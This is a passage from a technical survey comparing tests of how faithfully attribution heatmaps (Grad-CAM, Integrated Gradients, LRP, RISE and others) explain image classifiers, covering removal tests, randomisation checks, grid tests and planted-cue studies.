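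*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) reports an experiment that suggests how much accuracy a network loses because images with missing parts are unfamiliar to it. The researchers divided each validation image into 16 patches and hid the one whose removal most harmed the network's prediction. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 41.9%. After further training on images with one missing patch, it fell from 76.9% to 54.0%. The extra training could not restore the hidden content, so about a third of the original fall was probably due to unfamiliar images, although the network may also have learned to make better use of the remaining patches. Only a sixteenth of each image was hidden, whereas a deletion test continues until the whole image is gone.

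### ROAR

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 as an early answer to the objection. ROAR hides the highest-scoring pixels in the images, retrains the network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the network has now been trained on images with hidden pixels, if it still classifies well, those pixels weren't necessary. Using ROAR, Hooker and colleagues found that SmoothGrad makes heatmaps less faithful. Hesse and colleagues later found the same with a different test.

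ROAR requires training a new network for each attribution method and each amount of removal, so comparing 23 methods at ten levels would take 230 networks. ROAR also evaluates each heatmap on a different network from the one it was meant to explain, which both Nielsen et al. and Hesse et al. object to.

A less obvious problem is that the holes themselves can reveal the class. If a heatmap covers a dog exactly, removing those pixels leaves a black dog-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the shape. The accuracy then stays high even though the heatmap found the right pixels. Hesse and colleagues express this as the mutual information between the class $C$ and the mask $M$:

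$$I(C;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If knowing the class makes the mask easier to predict, $I$ is positive and the mask gives something away. If the mask is independent of the class, $I$ is zero.

### ROAD

ROAD, or "remove and debias", from 2022, doesn't retrain the network. It fills each removed pixel with a value computed from its neighbours, plus some noise, by solving a system of linear equations. The hole blends into its surroundings, so its outline gives less away. Vandersmissen and Oramas included ROAD in their comparison, removing the highest-scoring pixels first:

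| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | ROAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSISE | 0.129 | 0.635 | 0.166 |
| RISE | 0.134 | 0.642 | 0.170 |
| LRP | 0.071 | 0.603 | 0.199 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.169 | 0.616 | 0.201 |
| TAME | 0.176 | 0.611 | 0.206 |
| Occlusion | 0.088 | 0.501 | 0.238 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.059 | 0.500 | 0.292 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.101 | 0.387 | 0.447 |

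AdaSISE, a method related to RISE, takes its masks from the network's feature maps. TAME trains an attention layer to produce heatmaps.

ROAD and deletion both remove the most important pixels first and differ mainly in how they fill the removed pixels, yet their rankings of explanation methods have a correlation of −0.33. The correlation between the ROAD and insertion rankings is 0.90. Integrated Gradients ranks first on deletion but seventh on ROAD.

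A likely reason is that Integrated Gradients produces heatmaps of scattered single pixels. Filling thousands of them with a fixed colour covers the photograph in specks, which may confuse the network wherever they fall. ROAD can restore an isolated pixel almost perfectly from its neighbours, so removing it changes little. This suggests that the excellent deletion score was partly an artefact. But ROAD may be unfair to scattered heatmaps, since even a correctly identified pixel will seem unimportant if its neighbours contain the same information.

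### Removing one patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues designed the in-domain single-deletion score, IDSDS, to avoid both the unfamiliar pictures and the leak through the mask. It works as follows:

1. Divide every image into 16 patches and train the network for another 30 epochs, with one random patch hidden in half of the training images.
2. For each validation image, hide one patch at a time and record how far the class score falls.
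3. Add up the heatmap's attributions within each patch.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over all 50,000 validation images.

In symbols,

$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle A_{n,m}\big\rangle_m,\ \big\langle f(x_n) - f(x_n^{(m)})\big\rangle_m\Big)$$

where $A_{n,m}$ is the total attribution in patch $m$ of image $n$, $x_n^{(m)}$ is the image with that patch hidden, and $r$ is the rank correlation. In the toy photograph, hiding only the body lowers the probability by 0.60, hiding only the face by 0.50, and hiding only the grass by 0.10. If hiding the ball changes nothing, the heatmap that ranked face, body, ball and grass in that order gets a correlation of 0.6.

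Because the patches are chosen at random, the mask reveals nothing about the class. The same retrained network can be used to test all the attribution methods. The extra training takes about seven hours for a ResNet-50.

The retrained network is still a different network from the original. Hesse and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two give to the correct class. The average difference was 0.049, against 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The Grad-CAM maps of the original and retrained networks were also much more alike than those of the two architectures. Retraining is therefore unlikely to have changed the network's behaviour greatly, although the comparison is weak because two different architectures would be expected to differ more.

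The comparison covers 23 methods, counting variants. Two of them, attention rollout and a version of LRP for transformers, work only on ViTs. The table gives the scores of the other 21. All the scores are for a ResNet-50, except those for the two specially designed networks at the top.

| Method | IDSDS | IDSDS with absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 0.797 | |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.314 | |
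| Integrated Gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.236 | |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.213 | |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.111 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.192 | |
| RISE, zero fill | 0.131 | |
| Saliency map | | 0.127 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.102 | |
| Integrated Gradients with squared SmoothGrad | | 0.075 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.070 | 0.103 |
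| RISE, random-noise fill | 0.065 | |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.073 |
| Input × Gradient with SmoothGrad | −0.005 | 0.065 |

Even the best method for an ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 0.255, so its heatmaps agree rather weakly with the measured effects of the patches.

BagNet-33 and B-cos are intrinsically explainable models, meaning their design yields the explanation directly. BagNet-33 processes small regions separately and adds up their evidence. Hiding a patch removes little besides that patch's contribution, so the design nearly guarantees its very high score. Its accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 76.9% for the ResNet-50. B-cos, which changes the layers so that their weights align with the input, lost only about one point of accuracy.

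The sign of the attributions affected the results. A negative score marks a part of the image as evidence against the class, so hiding that part should raise the class score. Many researchers take absolute values, which makes such parts count as important. Taking absolute values halved the score of the best version of Integrated Gradients but helped some of the weaker methods. Earlier studies had found absolute values better, and Hesse and colleagues reproduced that result with ordinary deletion. But when they recomputed the heatmap after every deletion step, the raw values of the two plain versions of Integrated Gradients and of Input × Gradient did best. They suggest that the sign of an attribution matters most for small changes to the image, and its size for large ones.

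The choice of test changes the ranking considerably. Integrated Gradients with a random-noise baseline ranked first of 19 methods on IDSDS and fifteenth on ordinary deletion. The rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.37. The extra training explains little of this difference, which comes mainly from hiding one patch instead of more and more of the image. When Hesse and colleagues ran the single-patch test on the original network, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the IDSDS ranking.

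The settings have less influence on IDSDS rankings. Rankings with different fills correlated at 0.96 or more with the standard ranking, and those with 4 or 64 patches at 0.90 or more. With 64 patches, though, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so their scores differed little. IDSDS also can't measure differences within a patch, and like Occlusion it can miss evidence that appears twice.

### Model design and accuracy

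Deletion scores are hard to compare between models, because a model that gives more extreme probabilities has a different deletion curve even if its heatmaps are equally good. IDSDS uses only how the falls rank by size, so Hesse and colleagues could use it to compare model designs. Most attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on ViT-B/16. The ranking of methods stayed fairly stable across the three models. On ViT-B/16, the transformer version of LRP tied for first with Integrated Gradients, and attention rollout ranked in the middle.

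Deeper and wider ResNets had lower scores. Removing batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values, raised the scores, and removing the remaining constant terms raised most of them further. Heatmaps computed from the class score before softmax also did better than those computed from the probability.

Hesse and colleagues plotted each model's best IDSDS against its accuracy and found that more accurate models tended to have lower scores. They present this as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. For the same gain in accuracy, adding depth lowered IDSDS more than adding width did.

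Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. After the extra training, hiding the most important patch lowered accuracy by 27 points for ResNet-18, 21 for ResNet-152 and 18 for ViT-B/16. If single patches matter less to the more accurate models, their 16 drops in accuracy will be smaller and closer together, and so harder for any heatmap to rank. BagNet-33 doesn't fit this explanation, because its accuracy fell by only 13 points and it still had the highest IDSDS.

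### Comparison with random heatmaps

A random heatmap contains no information about the model, so it should score clearly worse than a real explanation on any useful test. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) checked this in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* for ten methods on three vision transformers (ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B) and three datasets (ImageNet and the small-image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

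Wu and colleagues used four common removal measures. Three remove the highest-scoring pixels first and track accuracy, probability or log-probability. The fourth, comprehensiveness, removes the lowest-scoring pixels first. On these measures, random heatmaps did about as well as several advanced methods, and sometimes better than Partial LRP, Transformer Attribution and ATTCAT, which are all designed for transformers. The charts showing this have rescaled axes, which makes the size of the differences hard to judge. The order of removal also mattered a great deal, as Integrated Gradients was the best method on the first three measures and the worst on comprehensiveness.

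One of their examples shows how a random heatmap can do so well. They removed pixels from a photograph of a linnet in steps of 10%, following two real heatmaps and a random one. In all three cases, the probability had fallen by more than 0.9 after 30% of the pixels were gone and hardly changed after that, so most of the curve was the same for a good heatmap as for a random one.

Their alternative, SaCo, sorts the pixels by score into ten equal groups and hides each group separately. It then compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score also causes the larger fall in probability, SaCo adds the difference between their scores, and otherwise it subtracts it. Dividing by the sum of all the differences gives a value between −1 and 1:

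$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the total score of group $i$, with the highest-scoring group first, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is 1 for a pair in the right order and −1 otherwise. For example, suppose three groups with scores of 6, 3 and 1 cause falls of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The pairs 6 with 3 and 6 with 1 are in the right order and add 3 and 5. The pair 3 with 1 is in the wrong order and subtracts 2. The result is $6/10 = 0.6$.

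Random heatmaps have an expected score of zero, and they scored close to that on all three datasets. On ImageNet, averaged over the three transformers, Transformer-MM, which combines attention with gradients across layers, scored highest at 0.456, followed by Transformer Attribution (0.390), rollout (0.245), Integrated Gradients (0.165) and Grad-CAM (0.114). LRP scored 0.012, hardly better than random heatmaps.

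Using gradients made a large difference. Attention weights from the last layer alone scored 0.184. Combining all layers raised this to 0.245, adding gradients to the last layer raised it to 0.378, and doing both gave 0.456.

SaCo's rankings of images correlated at only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of the older measures, which correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that SaCo captures something the older measures miss. Its clear separation of random heatmaps supports this, but a low correlation doesn't show which measure is right. SaCo still fills the hidden pixels with an average colour, so the objection about unnatural pictures applies to it too. The ranking also depends on the number of groups. ATTCAT came sixth with five groups and second with twenty.

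### Heatmaps trained on the metric

Two methods from 2026 train a network to produce heatmaps that score well on deletion and insertion. One is Ra-NEM, from *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* by Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, and the other is AHA, from Schinagl and colleagues. In both, the classifier stays fixed while a second network, the explainer, learns to output a heatmap for any image.

The deletion and insertion scores are hard to train on directly because they depend only on the ranking of the pixels. A tiny change in the attributions usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. AHA replaces the strict ranking with a soft one, in which a region can belong partly to the top $k$. It compares each region's attribution $a_i$ with evenly spaced target values $p_j$, one for each rank, using $-(a_i - p_j)^2$. It then turns the results into a table of how strongly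 each region occupies each rank. Training then lowers the deletion score and raises the insertion score.

At each training step, Ra-NEM picks a random $k$, shows the classifier only the top $k$ pixels, and rewards a high probability for the class the classifier originally predicted. The insertion score is an average over all values of $k$, so random values give a fair estimate of it.

Schinagl and colleagues report these results for ViT-B/16, averaged over the three fills. MDA is an older method that searches for the best-scoring patch order for each image separately.

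| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion − deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 13.645 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.369 | 0.251 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.212 | 0.014 |

The refinement steps briefly retrain the explainer on the image being explained. Without these steps, AHA scored worse than TIS, which has no training stage, on insertion and on the combined score. On ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, AHA had a much better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.174 against 0.275) but a worse insertion score, even after refinement (0.608 against 0.627).

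Møller and colleagues compared Ra-NEM with eight other methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, using black for deletion and blur for insertion. NEMt in the table is their earlier method.

| Model | Ra-NEM, insertion − deletion | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| VGG-16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

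Ra-NEM came first on three models and fifth on VGG-16. Its leads on ResNet-50 and ViT did not reach the paper's significance threshold of $p < 0.001$. The gaps between methods also depended on the fill. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM led RISE by 0.20 with a black fill and by 0.06 with a blurred one. Ra-NEM's main advantage may be speed, as it took an average of 0.004 seconds per heatmap, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE.

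A good score is weaker evidence of faithfulness if the method was trained on that score, because an explainer can improve it by finding what the classifier relies on or by finding holes that happen to confuse the classifier. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that training on single pixels could exploit weaknesses of the particular architecture, so they train on regions 8 to 32 pixels wide, vary the grid at random and penalise isolated peaks. These measures should reduce the problem, but the training pictures still have unnatural holes.

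Møller and colleagues argue that optimising the curves directly is principled if one accepts them as a measure of faithfulness. They trained with three fills and random values of $k$ so that the result would not depend on one setting. They also report that, on average, they had to black out the top 16.8% of the image as ranked by Ra-NEM to change a ResNet-50's prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE. This is also a removal test and has the same weakness.

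The check of Ra-NEM with randomised networks is more independent. Scrambling the classifier's weights produced heatmaps with an average correlation of only 0.05 with the originals, so the heatmaps do depend on the classifier. But Ra-NEM's explainer takes the classifier's internal features as input, so scrambling the weights would disturb its output even if it had only learned to outline objects.

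Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on measures they had not trained it for. It had the best ROAD score of four methods (0.160, against 0.169 for TIS) and came second to MDA on a measure that also uses the size of the attributions. It also outlined objects about as well as MDA, which is evidence of good localisation but little evidence of faithfulness.

In another experiment by Schinagl and colleagues, an explainer trained for ViT-B/32 scored 0.650 on ViT-B/16, only 9% less than the 0.715 of an explainer trained for ViT-B/16 itself. They see this as a practical advantage, since accurate models tend to use similar evidence. It also means that an explainer can get most of the score without being trained for the model it explains, perhaps because finding the object is usually enough.

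The most direct test used a cue that only one model relied on. Schinagl and colleagues retrained a ViT-B/16 with a small white circle in every training image of sunglasses, and it recognised every sunglasses image that had a circle. They applied an explainer trained for the original model. At first its heatmaps highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle, so they would have misled anyone looking for the shortcut. Over up to five refinement steps with the altered model, the heatmaps shifted to the circle. The refined heatmaps therefore reflected something specific to the altered model, which their deletion score alone could not have shown.

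## Tests with a known right answer

Some researchers design experiments so that they know part of the answer to what a model relied on in advance. They may destroy what the network has learned, disconnect part of the image from the output, plant a cue, or draw the images themselves. Each of these steps makes the test differ from ordinary ImageNet use, some much more than others.

### Networks with random weights

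A trained network and one with random weights compute different things, so their heatmaps should differ too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back until no trained weights were left. After each stage they compared the new heatmaps with the originals. In another version they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

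Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, produced nearly the same heatmaps throughout. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation result by the Grad-CAM map, did too. The heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, and Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing.

The result for Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient depended on how one measured similarity. In the heatmaps for a photograph of a junco, the bird was still recognisable after several stages. Both methods multiply something like a gradient by the image itself, so the image shows through even if the gradient is random. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. In this invented example, the gradients come first from a trained network and then from a random one:

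| Brightness | Trained gradient | Product | Random gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The pixels have the same order by absolute value in both networks, so the rank correlation is 1 without the signs and −1 with them. On ImageNet, the rank correlation of the signed heatmaps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the correlation of the absolute values stayed noticeably higher.

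Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. This experiment used only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two collections of small greyscale images, so it is less directly relevant to ImageNet than the experiment with random weights.

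An edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures much like those of Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues explain the likeness with a network that has a single 3 by 3 filter. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the heatmap even with a random filter.

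### The dispute over the randomisation check

The check does not produce one clear result for each method. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps using SSIM, which measures how similar two pictures are patch by patch. By this measure, the Grad-CAM maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the Guided Backpropagation maps did. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the experiment and found that every method that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. For Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation was close to zero once the last layer was random.

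Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute part of the result to the images. An ImageNet photograph often shows one object in the middle. A random CNN may respond to that object, as a trained one does. If so, the heatmaps for both networks should highlight it, and their similarity would not indicate a flaw in the method.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained and a random network should differ. In one, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the picture from the first group of five classes. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on such pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but both pictures for a random network or one without the fine-tuning. The plain gradient behaved the same way. The evidence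 is mainly example heatmaps, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check, done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods.

Researchers also disagree about using the randomisation check to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared it with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet images that replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients on the removal test, although Guided Backpropagation had done worse than those three on the randomisation check.

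One reason they give is that the check rewards noise. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. With variances of 0.04, a covariance of 0.02 and a typical constant of 0.0009, the factor is about 0.51. If both patches are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor falls to 0.01. A method that drew random dots would thus get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives the methods based on them an advantage.

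Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers still detect the same features and strong signals tend to dominate whatever random weights follow. By their formula, if two equally large groups of signals differ in strength by a factor of five, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more to a randomised unit than the stronger one. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals past a randomised layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so it was correct for the heatmap to stay similar.

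Binder and colleagues accept the check as a pass-or-fail test but reject it as a way of ranking methods that pass. This seems the most defensible reading, since the removal test they compare it with also has problems, as they acknowledge. Their position also weakens the case for methods built to do well on the check. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that LRP still outlines a bird after several blocks of the model are randomised, and presents a modified LRP that removes much of the outline. By Binder and colleagues' argument, some of that outline may have been a correct part of the explanation.

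Researchers still use the randomisation check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low correlation between heatmaps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the heatmaps highlight the regions the model uses. A low correlation isn't enough to show this, because heatmaps of pure noise would also have one.

### Several photographs in one grid

The randomisation check uses ordinary photographs, but it cannot show whether a heatmap highlights the right place. Grid tests can, at least roughly. In the version called GridPG, the tester joins four ImageNet photographs of different classes into a square of 448 by 448 pixels and makes a heatmap for one of the classes. The score is the share of the positive attribution $A^+$ that falls on the photograph $x_i$ of that class:

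$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect heatmap scores 1, and one that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25. The test needs no object boxes, because the borders of the photographs are known. But a CNN runs its filters over the whole grid and pools the results, so any photograph can affect any class score. If the grid contains dogs of two breeds, the network may use features of one dog as evidence for the other's breed. A heatmap that highlights both dogs would then be faithful but score below 1.

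Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) removed this ambiguity in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* with a test called DiFull. They run each photograph separately through the convolutional layers and its own copy of the classification layers, so the other three photographs cannot affect its score. A removal test gives a weaker guarantee, because a blacked-out region can still affect the network through its shape. Rao and colleagues also put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner, to catch methods that highlight anything typical of the class whether or not it affected the score.

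*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) applies the test to seven CNNs, with 2,000 heatmaps per method. The gradient methods were nearly perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, because hiding a disconnected photograph changes nothing. RISE, which had the best insertion score in Vandersmissen and Oramas's comparison, did poorly. Its random masks cover parts of several photographs at once, so irrelevant pixels get some of the credit for relevant ones visible in the same masks.

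Grad-CAM tended to highlight both photographs of the repeated class because it averages the gradient over all the cells. Suppose a feature map that responds to dog faces has a value of 4 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 in the other two, and only the top-left cell is connected to the output, with a gradient of 1. The average gradient is 0.25, and Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by it, so both dogs get an attribution of 1 and the score is 0.5. Input × Gradient multiplies each cell's value by its own gradient, so the dogs get 4 and 0, and the score is 1.

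This failure is certain, but it occurs only in networks where position matters. An ordinary ResNet averages each final feature map before it computes the class scores, so the gradient is the same at every position in a map and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. Rao and colleagues suggest that the failure could matter for models that learn to rely on one fixed area of the image.

DiFull uses real photographs and trained ImageNet weights, but nobody would deploy the altered network. Rao and colleagues also used only photographs that the original network classified with at least 99% confidence. The test cannot show whether a heatmap highlights the right parts of the correct photograph. A heatmap that covered the whole photograph evenly would score 1 even if the network had used only the dog's nose. Rao and colleagues therefore call a high score necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

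### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer and Integrated Gradients goes back to the pixels, so comparing the two methods also means comparing layers. Rao and colleagues applied each method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

On GridPG, the usual ranking of methods largely disappeared. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient put nearly as much positive attribution on the wrong photographs as on the right one when applied at the input, but did about as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM did very badly on early layers, where it highlighted edges in all four photographs. These methods scored higher towards the last layer in all seven networks.

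For a ResNet, the agreement at the last layer follows from the mathematics. If the class score is a weighted sum of the averages of the feature maps, then

$$S = b + \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

and Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient give the same positive attributions, up to a constant factor. So does Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. The agreement on VGG-19, which has several more layers before its output, is more informative because the design doesn't guarantee it.

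Heatmaps computed at the input score poorly partly because they contain fine noise. When Rao and colleagues blurred the Integrated Gradients heatmaps for VGG-19 with a filter 257 pixels wide, they scored higher on GridPG than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.3 to 0.78, meaning that they tended much more to do well on the same grids. Blurring Input × Gradient heatmaps improved scores on VGG-19, but not on the ResNets or on a VGG-19 with batch normalisation.

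One version of LRP did well at all three layers and better overall than any other method. It passes back only positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Versions that gave positive contributions little or no extra weight did badly at the input. Rao and colleagues think the successful version largely carries the last layer's good localisation back to the pixels and leaves out part of the computation in between. They also alter a network, without changing its output, so that LRP gives high scores to pixels that have no influence, which is an example of the defect Sundararajan and colleagues had objected to.

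### Watermarks and brightness

A grid shows whether a heatmap picks the right photograph, but developers usually want to know whether a classifier relies on the wrong part of a photograph. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made three datasets from photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. In the first, they added a pale, translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue to the class. In the second, they added it to half of each, so it gave no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 small CNNs on each dataset, using five random splits of the images and five random starting points.

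The table shows how well the networks separated dogs from cats. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat, so guessing gives 50%.

| Watermark in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with 50% of each | Tested with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| 50% of each | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
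| None | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks in the first row used the clue, since they did much worse when it stopped being reliable. Those in the second row did equally well in all three tests. Clark and colleagues made heatmaps for every test image with and without a watermark, and divided the average attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. The ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, whichever dataset the network had trained on. Since the watermark covers 12% of the pixels, a ratio of 2 means it received about 24% of the total attribution.

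The next table shows the share of the variation in this ratio that each factor explains for the two groups of networks whose training images included watermarks. Deconvolution is a relative of Guided Backpropagation, Gradient SHAP is a relative of Integrated Gradients, and the two versions of LRP treat negative contributions differently.

| Method | Watermark present in the test image | Watermark useful in training |
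|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |

A viewer would have had little chance of telling from these heatmaps which networks had learned the shortcut. The heatmaps put even more attribution on the watermark for networks that had never seen one in training than for the others.

Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly respond to visually salient features. To check this, they reversed the colour coding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The networks classified the images about as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. For Integrated Gradients, this is the baseline problem again,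 because bright pixels are far from a zero baseline in the normal coding and dark pixels are far from it in the reversed coding. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark.

A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Clark and colleagues changed the overall brightness, sometimes so that it revealed the class, and measured how much attribution went to the lightness channel. For every method except Deconvolution, attribution to that channel was higher for brighter test images and lower for darker ones, whether or not brightness had been a useful clue.

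These results are serious, but they do not show that the heatmaps were wrong every time they highlighted a watermark. Clark and colleagues look for features that carry information about the class, while a faithful heatmap shows what affected the output. A feature can affect the output even if it carries no information about the class. The watermarks probably did affect the networks trained without them, whose score fell from 89.8% to 84.7% when most of the dogs had one. The comparison between useful and useless watermarks is harder to dismiss, because the two groups of networks behaved very differently but their heatmaps were almost the same.

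The measurements also used absolute values, which had hurt Integrated Gradients in the IDSDS test. Repeating them with signed values might separate the networks better. The study's setup is simpler than typical ImageNet use, with two classes, images of 128 by 128 pixels and a CNN with three convolutional layers. The study does not cover Grad-CAM or any perturbation method.

### Triggers planted in an ImageNet model

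Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained a full ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contained a trigger. Some of the 12 triggers were small patches, some changed the style of the whole image, and some were everyday objects in the scene. The goal was for people to discover the triggers using interpretability tools.

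The 16 attribution methods often failed to point to the trigger, even on images that contained it. A developer looking for an unknown fault would face a harder task, because they would not normally have such images. Casper and colleagues also tested seven tools that generate new images to show what a network responds to, and added two variants of the best one. These tools don't need an image with the trigger. They helped people identify some of the triggers, but did not reliably reveal all of them.

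Apart from the triggers, this is close to ordinary ImageNet use, with a standard network, 1,000 classes and real photographs. TRoVe, a method for finding reliance on static cues, extends planted biases to video models.

### Synthetic birds

FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, before their IDSDS test, uses computer-generated cartoon birds instead of photographs. The birds belong to 50 invented species, which differ in their beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. Because a program draws each bird, it can draw the same bird again without its beak. The new picture has no black hole or blurred patch, and the training images include incomplete birds, so a missing beak is not new to the network.

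The reference value for a part's importance is the fall in the class score when that part is removed. Hesse and colleagues add up the attributions within each part and compare the totals with these values. Because the comparison is between parts, it also works for explanations that are not heatmaps. The researchers tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

FunnyBirds avoids the main weakness of removal tests on photographs, but it is less realistic. Its birds have few distinguishing features, and its designers chose how the species differ. An ImageNet model may recognise a real bird by its plumage, its surroundings or a combination of unnamed cues. Like Occlusion, the test can also miss evidence that appears twice.

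### Exact answers against realism

Supporters of controlled tests argue that ordinary photographs can't settle whether an explanation is correct. Clark and colleagues note that nobody fully knows which features are relevant in real data. Rao and colleagues designed DiFull to separate the behaviour of the attribution method from that of the model. Yona and Greenfeld want more tests on partly artificial tasks, to find the best method for a given task rather than rule methods out altogether.

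Binder and colleagues object that a randomised network differs so much from a trained one that it is unclear what practical property the randomisation check measures. Removal tests also create unnatural conditions, but they examine the network that people will use. A planted answer can also be too easy to find. Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions in medical images may stand out so much that methods which simply highlight striking features score better than they should.

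The tests also rank methods differently. Guided Backpropagation fails the randomisation check on ImageNet but is nearly perfect on DiFull, while Grad-CAM passes the randomisation check, at least in Adebayo and colleagues' judgement, but fails on DiFull. Both sets of results can be right, because the randomisation check measures sensitivity to the weights and DiFull measures whether a method credits disconnected regions. Averaging the results into one ranking would hide this difference.

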